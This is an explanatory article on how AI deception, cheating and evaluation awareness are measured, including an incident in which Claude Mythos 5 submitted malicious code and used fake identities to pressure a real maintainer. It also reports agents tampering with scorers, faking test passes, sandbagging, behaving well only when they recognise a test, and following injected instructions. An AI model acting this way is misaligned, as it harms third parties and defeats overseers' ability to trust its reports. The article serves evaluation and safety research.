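Scenario tests check for that second kind of deception. Testers give an agent a job, some tools and something to gain by hiding what it does, but they don't tell it to lie. An early, often-cited example comes from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4. The model pretended to be visually impaired so that a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out.

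In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could master language. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits to their animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that research on scheming risks repeating these mistakes.

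The most famous ape anecdote is about Washoe, a chimpanzee who signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have named the water and then the bird. We can't tell which from a single episode, however carefully someone describes it.

Stories about AI models can have the same flaw. Suppose an agent reads an email saying that models scoring above 50% on a maths test will be retired, and then scores below 50% in 30 of 100 runs. The agent may be failing on purpose to avoid being retired, or it may be bad at maths. If it also scores below 50% in 28 of another 100 runs, where the email is about parking spaces, the threat made almost no difference and the agent is probably just bad at maths.

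If the agent does badly in only three of the runs with the parking email, the threat clearly affects its performance. But an email about being retired might simply distract the agent, so the researchers would still want to check that it can solve the problems it got wrong, for example by asking about them neutrally, as MASK does.

A claim about a model's behavior is easier to test if it describes what happened, as in "the model scored lower after reading the email." Saying "the model wanted to survive" adds a motive that the record of the run doesn't contain.

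The anecdotes are still useful despite this critique, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a model can deceive somebody. But before a company gives an agent access to its accounts, it needs to know how often models deceive and why, and a single case can't establish either.

### Cheating leaves a record

Cheating on a task is easier to observe than lying, because the log of a run shows what the agent did. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It runs each model through 25 scenarios, calculates the share of runs in each scenario that involve cheating, and averages those shares. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data.

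The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

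| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Chance can't plausibly explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, but the gap between the top two models may reflect only a handful of runs. If every scenario had only five runs, scores would move in steps of 0.8 points. GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% falls between two steps, so some scenarios probably had more than five.

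An average over scenarios can also hide where the cheating happens. GPT-6.2 Astra would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 4% if it cheated in every run of one scenario and never elsewhere. Someone whose work resembles that scenario would greatly underestimate the cheating if they relied on the average.

UK AISI looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skills, where the rules limit which systems an agent may attack. It counts a run as cheating if the agent goes beyond those systems or does something the rules prohibit. Every model tried to cheat, according to the title of The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute's results aren't comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks and definitions differ.

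UK AISI used a language model to search the logs, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because this search may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each successful case of cheating that it reported from its own logs, but it also warns of missed cases. Human review removes false accusations but doesn't find cheating that nobody flagged.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in tasks that agents carry out on a command line. A program can then detect whether an agent used one. This avoids relying on human inspectors or model judges, both of which can be unreliable. But a program built to detect planted cheats may miss one that an agent invents.

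### How far cheating is evidence of deception

Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams share. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. It crossed a boundary, but it's unclear whether it deceived anyone. It may have hidden the deletion, or it may not have realised that this was worth reporting.

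A second agent might rewrite a failing test so that it always passes, then tell its user that it has fixed the bug. If its log shows that it knew the bug was still there, this is about as clear a case of deception as a test can produce. Both agents cheated, but only the second made a claim that it evidently knew was false.

Some cheating may not involve knowingly breaking a rule. NIST describes agents that solve a task by finding information that the test's designers didn't mean to make available. An agent with a search tool might reasonably treat looking things up as part of the task.

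A model's written reasoning can help in testing for deception. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but carried them out anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own exceptions as acceptable. Ignorance of the rules can't explain such runs, but they don't necessarily show deception, because an agent can knowingly break a rule without misleading anyone about it.

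A cheating rate therefore doesn't measure how often an agent deceives. The difference matters because an agent that cheats and openly explains how is much less dangerous than one that conceals it. Testers could get closer to a deception rate by scoring separately whether the agent broke a rule, whether its log shows that it knew it was breaking one, and whether its final report was false.

Cheating may still be a warning sign. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that such a model will also cause trouble when the stakes are higher. InternetUA cites an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. The study supports the argument for models that learn to cheat in training, but it doesn't show that a model with a 4% cheating rate is four or five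 times as likely to commit fraud as one with a 0.8% rate.

### One bad example can change the rate

An agent's low rate when working alone may not hold when it works with others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Vaid registered the experiments in advance and included comparison conditions, so the study avoids much of what Summerfield and colleagues criticise.

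In the first round, 33% of agents cheated when the record was empty and their instructions were that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone.

The most informative experiments changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", but most also copied one labelled "rejected". When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

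Vaid concludes that exposure alone spreads the behaviour. But part of the effect may come from agents seeing a cheat accepted and concluding, fairly sensibly, that the people giving them instructions will accept cheating. That explanation works less well for the rejected cheats. Either way, a company that runs hundreds of agents on a shared project can't rely on a cheating rate measured with one agent at a time.

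### What zero cases in 300 runs can rule out

Suppose a tester runs an agent 300 times and finds no deception. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If an agent deceives its user with probability p in each run, its chance of completing 300 independent runs without deceiving is (1 − p)^300. That chance is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. So an agent that deceives its user in one run out of a hundred would still have about a 5% chance of passing the whole test.

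If a model doesn't deceive in any of n test runs, the upper limit on its rate of deception is roughly 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a deception. Low rates still matter when agents do many tasks. If they did a million a day, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 deceptions daily, and a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 100.

The calculation gives too low an upper limit if the runs aren't independent. If the 300 runs consist of 25 scenarios repeated 12 times each, and the agent always behaves the same way within a scenario, the tester has only 25 independent observations and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 11%. This is a realistic concern, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lies on MASK were concentrated on certain prompts. Adding new scenarios is usually more informative than repeating old ones.

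Missed cases raise the limit further. If a monitor catches only 80% of deceptions, 300 clean runs are compatible with a rate as high as about 1.2%. False alarms make deception look more common than it is. Suppose one run in 1,000 is deceptive and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. In 100,000 runs there would be 100 deceptions and about 1,000 false alarms, so even if the monitor caught every deception, about ten out of eleven flags would be wrong.

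Testers can find more cases of deception by choosing situations that tempt a model to lie, as MASK does. But the more they do this, the less their results reflect how often the model lies in ordinary work. A model may also behave better because it recognises the test, and running the same scenarios more times would not fix that.

### The shortage of labelled lies

A detector that reads a model's internal calculations might catch lies that can't be identified from its answers alone. Researchers could record those calculations during known lies and honest answers, then train a program to tell them apart. To find out whether the detector works, they need cases that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the necessary examples don't yet exist.

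Lies are easiest to label when a researcher has instructed the model to tell them. If the instructions tell a model to claim that Paris is in Italy, the claim is clearly false and the model clearly has the correct information. But a detector trained on such cases may learn to recognise the instruction to lie, and then miss lies told without one. Unprompted lies matter most and are the hardest to label, for the same reasons that scenario tests are hard to interpret.

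Wrong labels also distort the detector's score. MASK's automatic results differed from the human ones 13.6% of the time. If labels were wrong that often, a perfect detector would appear to be only 86.4% accurate, and a worse detector that had learned the labelling program's mistakes could score higher.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind also consider several ways around the shortage, which they think are valuable but probably not enough on their own. For instance, researchers could train a model to lie about a particular subject, so that they know exactly when it is lying. But a lie trained into a model may look different inside the model from one that arose by accident.

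### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

Imperfect tests can still affect which models companies release. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks.

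Failing a deception test is stronger evidence than passing one. A few clear cases show that a model sometimes deceives people, but a model that passes may still deceive rarely or in situations that nobody tested. A pass is even weaker evidence if the developer keeps adjusting the model until it does well on the same tests.

Tests by outsiders help with that last problem. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's private scenarios, so it also behaves well outside OpenAI's own tests. It is harder to tell how much it improved on GPT-6.1 Astra, because Gray Swan's tracker covers released models.

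## Models that recognise they are being tested

A model may recognise during a run that it is being tested, even in Gray Swan's private scenarios. If it behaves well only because it has recognised the test, its low cheating rate is weak evidence of how it will treat a customer's files.

### Which scores suffer

A model's awareness that it is being tested distorts results least when the output itself demonstrates the ability, as a correct proof does. Tests of conduct are more vulnerable, because a model may behave well only when it suspects a test. Suppose a model recognises 80% of a test's scenarios as tests and always behaves well in those, but breaks the rules in 10% of the others. The test will show a violation rate of 2%, but if the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary work, its rate there will be close to 10%.

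More runs of the same kind don't solve this. If a model deceives in none of 300 runs, the upper limit on its rate of deception is normally about 1%. But if it recognised 80% of those runs as tests, only the other 60 are evidence about how it behaves in ordinary work, and the limit rises to about 5%.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave badly because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. If it also suspects that somebody is judging its conduct, it may behave better instead.

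A model can also underperform on purpose on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do so if it predicted that its developer would hold back any model that is good at hacking. Because a low score is easy to fake, it is much weaker evidence of inability than a correct proof is of ability. Researchers can check whether the model solves the same problems in a setting where it has no reason to fail, but if it recognises both settings as tests, it may fail in both.

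### Asking models to spot the test

One way to measure whether a model recognises tests is to show it transcripts of tests and of real use and ask which are which. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5. A model that labels 80% of the tests and 20% of the real conversations as tests scores 0.8. According to Li and colleagues, the highest scores among the nine models in Needham's study were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks.

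Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

A model's answer can depend heavily on how the question is worded. On transcripts from two benchmarks that imitate real work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive behind the conversation, but nearly always did when asked about its origin. Li and colleagues therefore chose, for each model, up to five questions that brought out the most recognition. A fixed set of questions understated some models' scores by up to 0.08.

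All the models judged conversations written by Claude models to be more lifelike than those written by GPT or Gemini models. A model could therefore seem better at spotting tests just because the real conversations in its pool came from Claude. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. A model could hide its ability to recognise tests by answering badly.

A model that scores 0.8 can't tell tests from real work well enough to behave well only in tests. If the model in the example above behaved better whenever it suspected a test, it would also behave better in a fifth of its real work. The score of 0.95 on agent tasks is much less reassuring.

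### What models write and what they register

Asking a model whether it is being tested may make it suspect a test when it otherwise wouldn't have. Researchers can avoid this by reading the model's written reasoning instead. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of its runs, as cited by Li and colleagues. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training.

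Models can recognise a test without mentioning it. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (a developer's report on its tests of a new model), Anthropic called rates of evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". For the earlier Mythos Preview, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. The rate was highest in the scenarios that matter most for safety, such as those about resisting shutdown.

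In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared six open models' written responses with their internal activity. They recorded this activity on 16 pairs of prompts, in which the model was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the two was a direction, or pattern of activity, associated with being tested. In every model, this pattern separated ordinary conversations from MASK's honesty prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the MASK prompts showed no sign that the model was aware of a test. The pattern's strength on a prompt was at most weakly correlated with whether the model mentioned a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models a random direction gave one at least as high.

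So if a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a test, that is poor evidence that the model hasn't noticed one. The internal measure is also rough, because the 0.7 comes from the best of many layers in each model, and MASK's prompts differ from casual conversation in many ways besides being part of a test.

Outsiders can already conclude less from tests because some models recognise them. Heidari and colleagues mention an evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs too often referred to the fact that it was being tested.

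### Does noticing change anything?

A model may recognise that it is being tested without behaving any differently. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to change how strongly the model recognises the test while keeping the task the same.

One method is steering, which means adding a direction like Heidari's to the model's internal activity while it writes. When Heidari and colleagues did this, models' mentions of being tested rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This shows that the direction affects what models say about tests, but not that it affects how honestly they behave. Li and colleagues cite three other groups, including Anthropic, that strengthened or removed such directions and saw changes in safety-relevant behaviour. In their 2025 study of covert actions, Apollo Research and OpenAI similarly found that awareness of an alignment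 test made models less likely to act covertly, and unawareness made them more likely to.

This is good evidence that recognition can cause good behaviour. Using it to correct a test score is harder, because steering can also disturb other things. At some steering strengths, one of Heidari's models returned nothing. Steering equally hard in a random direction helps separate the effect of recognition from the effect of the disturbance.

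### The attack on a real software project

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking test in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The agents had access to the real internet, and UK AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full capabilities. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

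In the worst case, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test, and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

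Faulty test instructions were partly to blame. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the instructions in some runs prohibited the intended solution, and Mythos 5 attempted it in seven of ten such runs. But UK AISI notes that agents also exceeded the permitted limits in runs with correct instructions.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It may have sincerely believed this and made a dangerous mistake about where the test ended, or it may have been using the claim as an excuse.

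### Replaying the incident

To find out which, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) restarted the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, and the researchers edited that summary. They inserted up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that attacking the project would have real consequences. Another model simulated everything the agent did from then on, so nothing reached the internet.

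The clarifications changed how Mythos 5 described the attack but did not stop it from continuing. With about four of them, when asked separately, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays, which would be unlikely if its true rate of continuing were below about 89%.

The researchers then also added a section telling the model not to attack, and it still continued in three of 25 replays. Those three are worrying, but the drop is just as informative, because a direct order worked far better than facts about who would get hurt. Both the facts and the order were in the model's own summary, alongside its earlier plans for the attack. A model might give them more weight if they were in the user's instructions.

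Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad. In 90% of its answers to that question, it cited a project file meant for AI coding assistants, although plenty of human programmers have such files. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a fake environment, although it was itself released in June 2026. Every reason the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that let it continue. The longer the attack went on, the more often it said the maintainer was simulated, although most of what it saw during the attack suggested the maintainer was real.

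Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that help to finish a task. They had no access to the details of training, so this explanation is a guess, but the pattern is fairly convincing. Because of it, a model's statement that it is in a simulation doesn't show that it would have behaved differently if it had believed the situation was real.

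### Why newer models attacked less

The same team then built 100 simulated scenarios with similar temptations. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't try, the main obstacle mentioned in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
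| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it ran into practical difficulties. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have overcome them.

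The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed. But the newer models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, although it identified the test's purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from the models recognising the test.

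The stated reasons fit Anthropic's explanation. Newer Claude models mostly declined because the attack was harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5 mostly gave up because it was stuck. But a model that has recognised an alignment test would probably also write that the attack was harmful or out of scope. The researchers read the replays of the original incident by hand and found that models that suspected such a test generally didn't attack, which supports the view that models declined because they recognised the test.

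Recognition could explain the whole decline only if it were nearly perfect. Suppose Mythos 5.1 is no better aligned than Mythos 5, so that it attacks in 60% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of those it does. It would have to recognise 99.5% of the runs to have an overall attack rate of 0.3%. That seems unlikely for models that score under 0.9 at telling tests from real use, but these scenarios may be unusually easy to recognise, and some recognition never appears in the reasoning.

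Anthropic's own simulations show a much smaller improvement. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. That is less than a threefold reduction, compared with a 200-fold reduction in UK AISI's scenarios. The two tests count different things, so neither figure is wrong, but it would be a mistake to quote the 200-fold figure as the improvement in the model.

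Better training probably accounts for some of the decline. Anthropic could find out how much by using steering to suppress Mythos 5.1's recognition that it is being tested, then seeing whether the attacks come back. If they stayed rare, the case that alignment has improved would be much stronger.

GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have carried out supply-chain attacks partly because it thought nobody could get hurt. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, accept that this may have driven some of the behaviour but still find the behaviour concerning. They also added a line to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had attacked most often, unsanctioned actions then fell from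 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In those four runs, the model broke an explicit rule, which is bad conduct whether or not anyone could get hurt.

A model's belief that it is in a simulation can also be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model is therefore unsafe if it behaves well only when it thinks the consequences are real.

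### Making tests harder to recognise

The obvious remedy is to make scenarios more realistic. Souly and colleagues gave the model that simulates the environment tools for calculations it kept getting wrong. They also had it use extra turns to redo any response in which the tested model noticed an error. These changes take researchers' time and more computing, and GPT-6 Astra still usually recognised the simulation. OpenAI's models did so more often from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, so a simulation that is realistic enough for one model may not be for the next.

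Tests are most realistic when they run in a real environment, but UK AISI's incident shows that this carries risks. For this kind of test, UK AISI now requires its researchers to justify internet access, which used to be the default. This makes the tests safer but gives models more signs that they are being tested.

Replaying real use is an easier way to get realistic material. OpenAI researchers take a real conversation, remove the model's last response and have a new model write a replacement. Real requests contain typos, half-finished files and digressions that test designers rarely think of. But when Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine messages, the conversations still showed signs of which model had originally produced them. Replays of agents' work have a bigger problem, because the new agent may do something the old one didn't, and the result then has to be simulated. Järviniemi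 and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results for this reason. Developers also need permission to use people's conversations, and old conversations contain few of the rare temptations to misbehave that matter most.

### Watching real use and reading internal activity

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that tests before release can no longer be the main safeguard and that developers should rely more on releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use. Real use is not a test, though models sometimes mistake it for one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed awareness of a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic.

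The main drawback of monitoring is that it may catch harm only after it has happened. UK AISI noticed the attack on 28 July, when its security team saw unusual network traffic, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July.

Searching the logs also takes a lot of work. After its own incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests, training and other internal work. A first filter picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The review found no further cases as serious as the four already known. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of those four because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access.

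Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also fail when motivated reasoning misleads both the model and the monitor. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate.

Readings of internal activity could help here, since they don't depend on what a model writes. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goals, and that its internal activity at the time indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. But a monitor with readings as rough as Heidari's would miss many cases and raise many false alarms.

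Such readings also require access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually don't have for the leading commercial models. A reading can show only that a model recognised a test. If a model did this in 30% of its runs and behaved well in all of them, researchers would still have to suppress the recognition and rerun those scenarios to find out whether it had affected the model's behaviour.

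## Testing whether a model can be deceived

An agent that handles someone's money or email will sometimes deal with people who lie to it. Testing whether a model can be deceived is in one respect easier than testing whether it lies, because researchers write the false messages and know which ones are false. They give the model a mixture of true and false messages and record what it says it believes or what it does. Recording what it does is better, because a model may write that an invoice looks suspicious and pay it anyway.

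If every message in the test were false, a model that rejected them all would get a perfect score, though it would be useless as a buyer or an assistant. Researchers therefore need to measure both how often the model accepts false messages and how often it rejects true ones.

### Ten frauds among 100 offers

Suppose two agents each receive 100 offers, ten of them fraudulent. Agent A accepts one fraud and rejects 30 genuine offers, while Agent B accepts three frauds and rejects two genuine offers. Each genuine offer rejected costs the agent 10.

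| | Agent A | Agent B | An agent that rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds accepted (of 10) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Genuine offers rejected (of 90) | 30 | 2 | 90 |
| Total loss if a fraud costs 100 | 400 | 320 | 900 |
| Total loss if a fraud costs 200 | 500 | 620 | 900 |

B is better when a fraud costs 100, A is better when it costs 200, and they lose the same amount when it costs 140. A buyer of office supplies and a bank could therefore sensibly choose different agents based on the same test results.

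The choice also depends on how common fraud is, and tests usually contain far more fraud than ordinary business does. If only one offer in 100 were fraudulent and the agents' error rates stayed the same, A would lose about 350 on average and B about 82, even if each fraud cost 200.

Agent A may also be more suspicious of everything rather than better than B at recognising fraud. If the apparent suspiciousness of frauds and of genuine offers follows two bell curves of equal width, then making B strict enough to accept only one fraud in ten would lead it to reject nine or ten genuine offers, compared with A's 30. Telling B to be more careful might be enough to achieve this. But the test included only ten frauds, so the difference between accepting one and accepting three could easily be luck.

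### Arguing a model out of its answer

Persuasion tests resemble MASK, the honesty test that compares a model's answers with and without pressure. Researchers record the model's first answer, have a person or another model argue for a different one, and check whether the tested model changes its answer.

In half of the cases in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), the model started with the right answer and was given an argument for a wrong one. In the other half, it started with a wrong answer and was given an argument for the right one. A model that never changes its answer therefore scores 50%, as does one that always accepts the argument.

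Training models only to resist persuasion made them better at keeping right answers but left them unable to accept corrections. Training them only to accept persuasion had roughly the opposite effect. Training them to do both gave the best overall accuracy. When a strong model, Llama 3.1 70B, discussed questions with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the pair's accuracy depended on which model spoke first. After training to do both, their accuracy was high in either order.

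The Llama models are old, so these results don't show how easily current models give in. The test also partly measures knowledge, since a model that knows a subject well can more easily tell a good argument from a bad one.

If a user insists five times that an answer is wrong and gives no new reason, a model that gives in on the fifth attempt has probably yielded to pressure. But if the user gives new evidence each time, the model may be right to change its answer. Researchers can distinguish yielding to pressure from responding to evidence by comparing repeated assertions with new arguments over the same number of turns.

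### False premises and hidden instructions

The falsehood can also be part of the question. "Why did Norway leave the European Union?" falsely assumes that Norway was once a member, and a model that invents a reason has accepted that premise. To test whether a model also rejects true premises, researchers can ask the same question about the United Kingdom, which did leave. A model that objects to both questions or answers both has not distinguished the false premise from the true one.

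AbstentionBench, the collection of unanswerable questions, includes some with false premises. The prompt that made models abstain more often on it didn't make them refuse many answerable questions, so they had become better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, rather than just more likely to refuse any question.

Agents that read web pages, emails and files face a different problem, called indirect prompt injection. Someone hides an instruction in a document, hoping the agent will follow it as if it came from the user. To test for this, researchers give the agent an ordinary task, place such an instruction in something it has to read, and record whether the agent obeys.

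Google reports that 0.0% of attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded in Gray Swan's test of this kind, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*. This is an excellent result, but the figure is rounded, so the rate could be anything below 0.05%, or one in 2,000. An attacker who can reach thousands of agents might still succeed occasionally, and can change methods after each failure.

The 0.0% also covers only one of the two errors, obeying instructions the agent should ignore. Agents often need to follow instructions in a document, for example when a user asks one to complete a form according to its attached notes. An agent that ignored all such notes would be safe from hidden instructions but couldn't do the job. Attack success is therefore most informative when reported with the agent's success on tasks that require following instructions in a document.

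### Markets with dishonest sellers

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulated market in which some AI agents act for customers and others for businesses. The agents search for each other, ask questions, negotiate and pay. The customers and businesses are invented, so researchers can control what each seller offers and what it claims to offer. Researchers measure the economic welfare the market produces and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias.

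Welfare reflects both errors. Suppose a customer values a good meal at $30. An honest restaurant sells one for $20, so the customer gains $10 by buying it. A dishonest restaurant promises the same meal for $18 but serves one worth $5, so the customer loses $13. An agent that refuses both restaurants avoids the $13 loss but gives up the $10 gain.

But the customer's gain also depends on how well the agent searches and bargains. An agent that believes every lie but bargains very well could gain as much for the customer as a careful one that pays full price. Researchers can check for this by rerunning the same market with only honest sellers and measuring how much the agent's result improves.

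### Whether this is one ability

In all these tests, someone tries to misuse the model's trust, but the tests require different things of it. To resist a false argument, the model needs knowledge or reasoning. To catch a false premise, it has to notice a claim that nobody is arguing for. A hidden instruction such as "send this file to the following address" is neither true nor false, so the model has to work out whose orders to follow. When dealing with a dishonest seller, it may need to check a claim before paying, which is a form of information seeking.

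A model could easily be good at one of these and bad at another. An agent that never obeys instructions in emails might still believe an email that says a supplier's bank details have changed.

To find out whether one ability explains the results, researchers would need to give the same few dozen models all of these tests and see whether the rankings agree. They would also have to control for model age and size, because newer and larger models tend to do better on nearly everything. Until they do this, a developer who reports that a model strongly resists hidden instructions has not shown that it resists other kinds of deception.

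### A year of running a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a business simulation by the San Francisco company Andon Labs, an AI agent gets $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. To do well, it must plan, use good judgement and resist deception. It searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, day of the week, season and weather.

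Some suppliers quote absurd prices or offer one deal and deliver another. Even honest ones bargain hard, deliveries can be late, and a trusted supplier may go out of business. Customers can demand refunds at any time. The agent's instructions state that only its year-end balance counts.

An agent can't win by refusing to deal with any supplier, because the machine costs $2 a day and the agent would run out of money after 250 days. The simulation ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

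A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens on average. This is far more than fits in its context window, so it has to rely on notes, reminders and summaries of its earlier work.

In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with an average of $16,484 and GPT-6 Astra was second with $15,515, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude Fable 5.2 was twelfth with $9,628. The benchmark's designers have calculated that a good strategy could make about $63,000, so the test is far from saturated.

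These averages typically come from five runs, and the runs differ a lot. Andon Labs gives a margin of $2,094 either way for Claude Opus 5 and $1,181 for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 5's average was only $245 higher than Opus 4.7's, so there is no good evidence that it is better at running the business. GPT-6 Astra's lead of more than $4,300 over Opus 5 is much more likely to be real.

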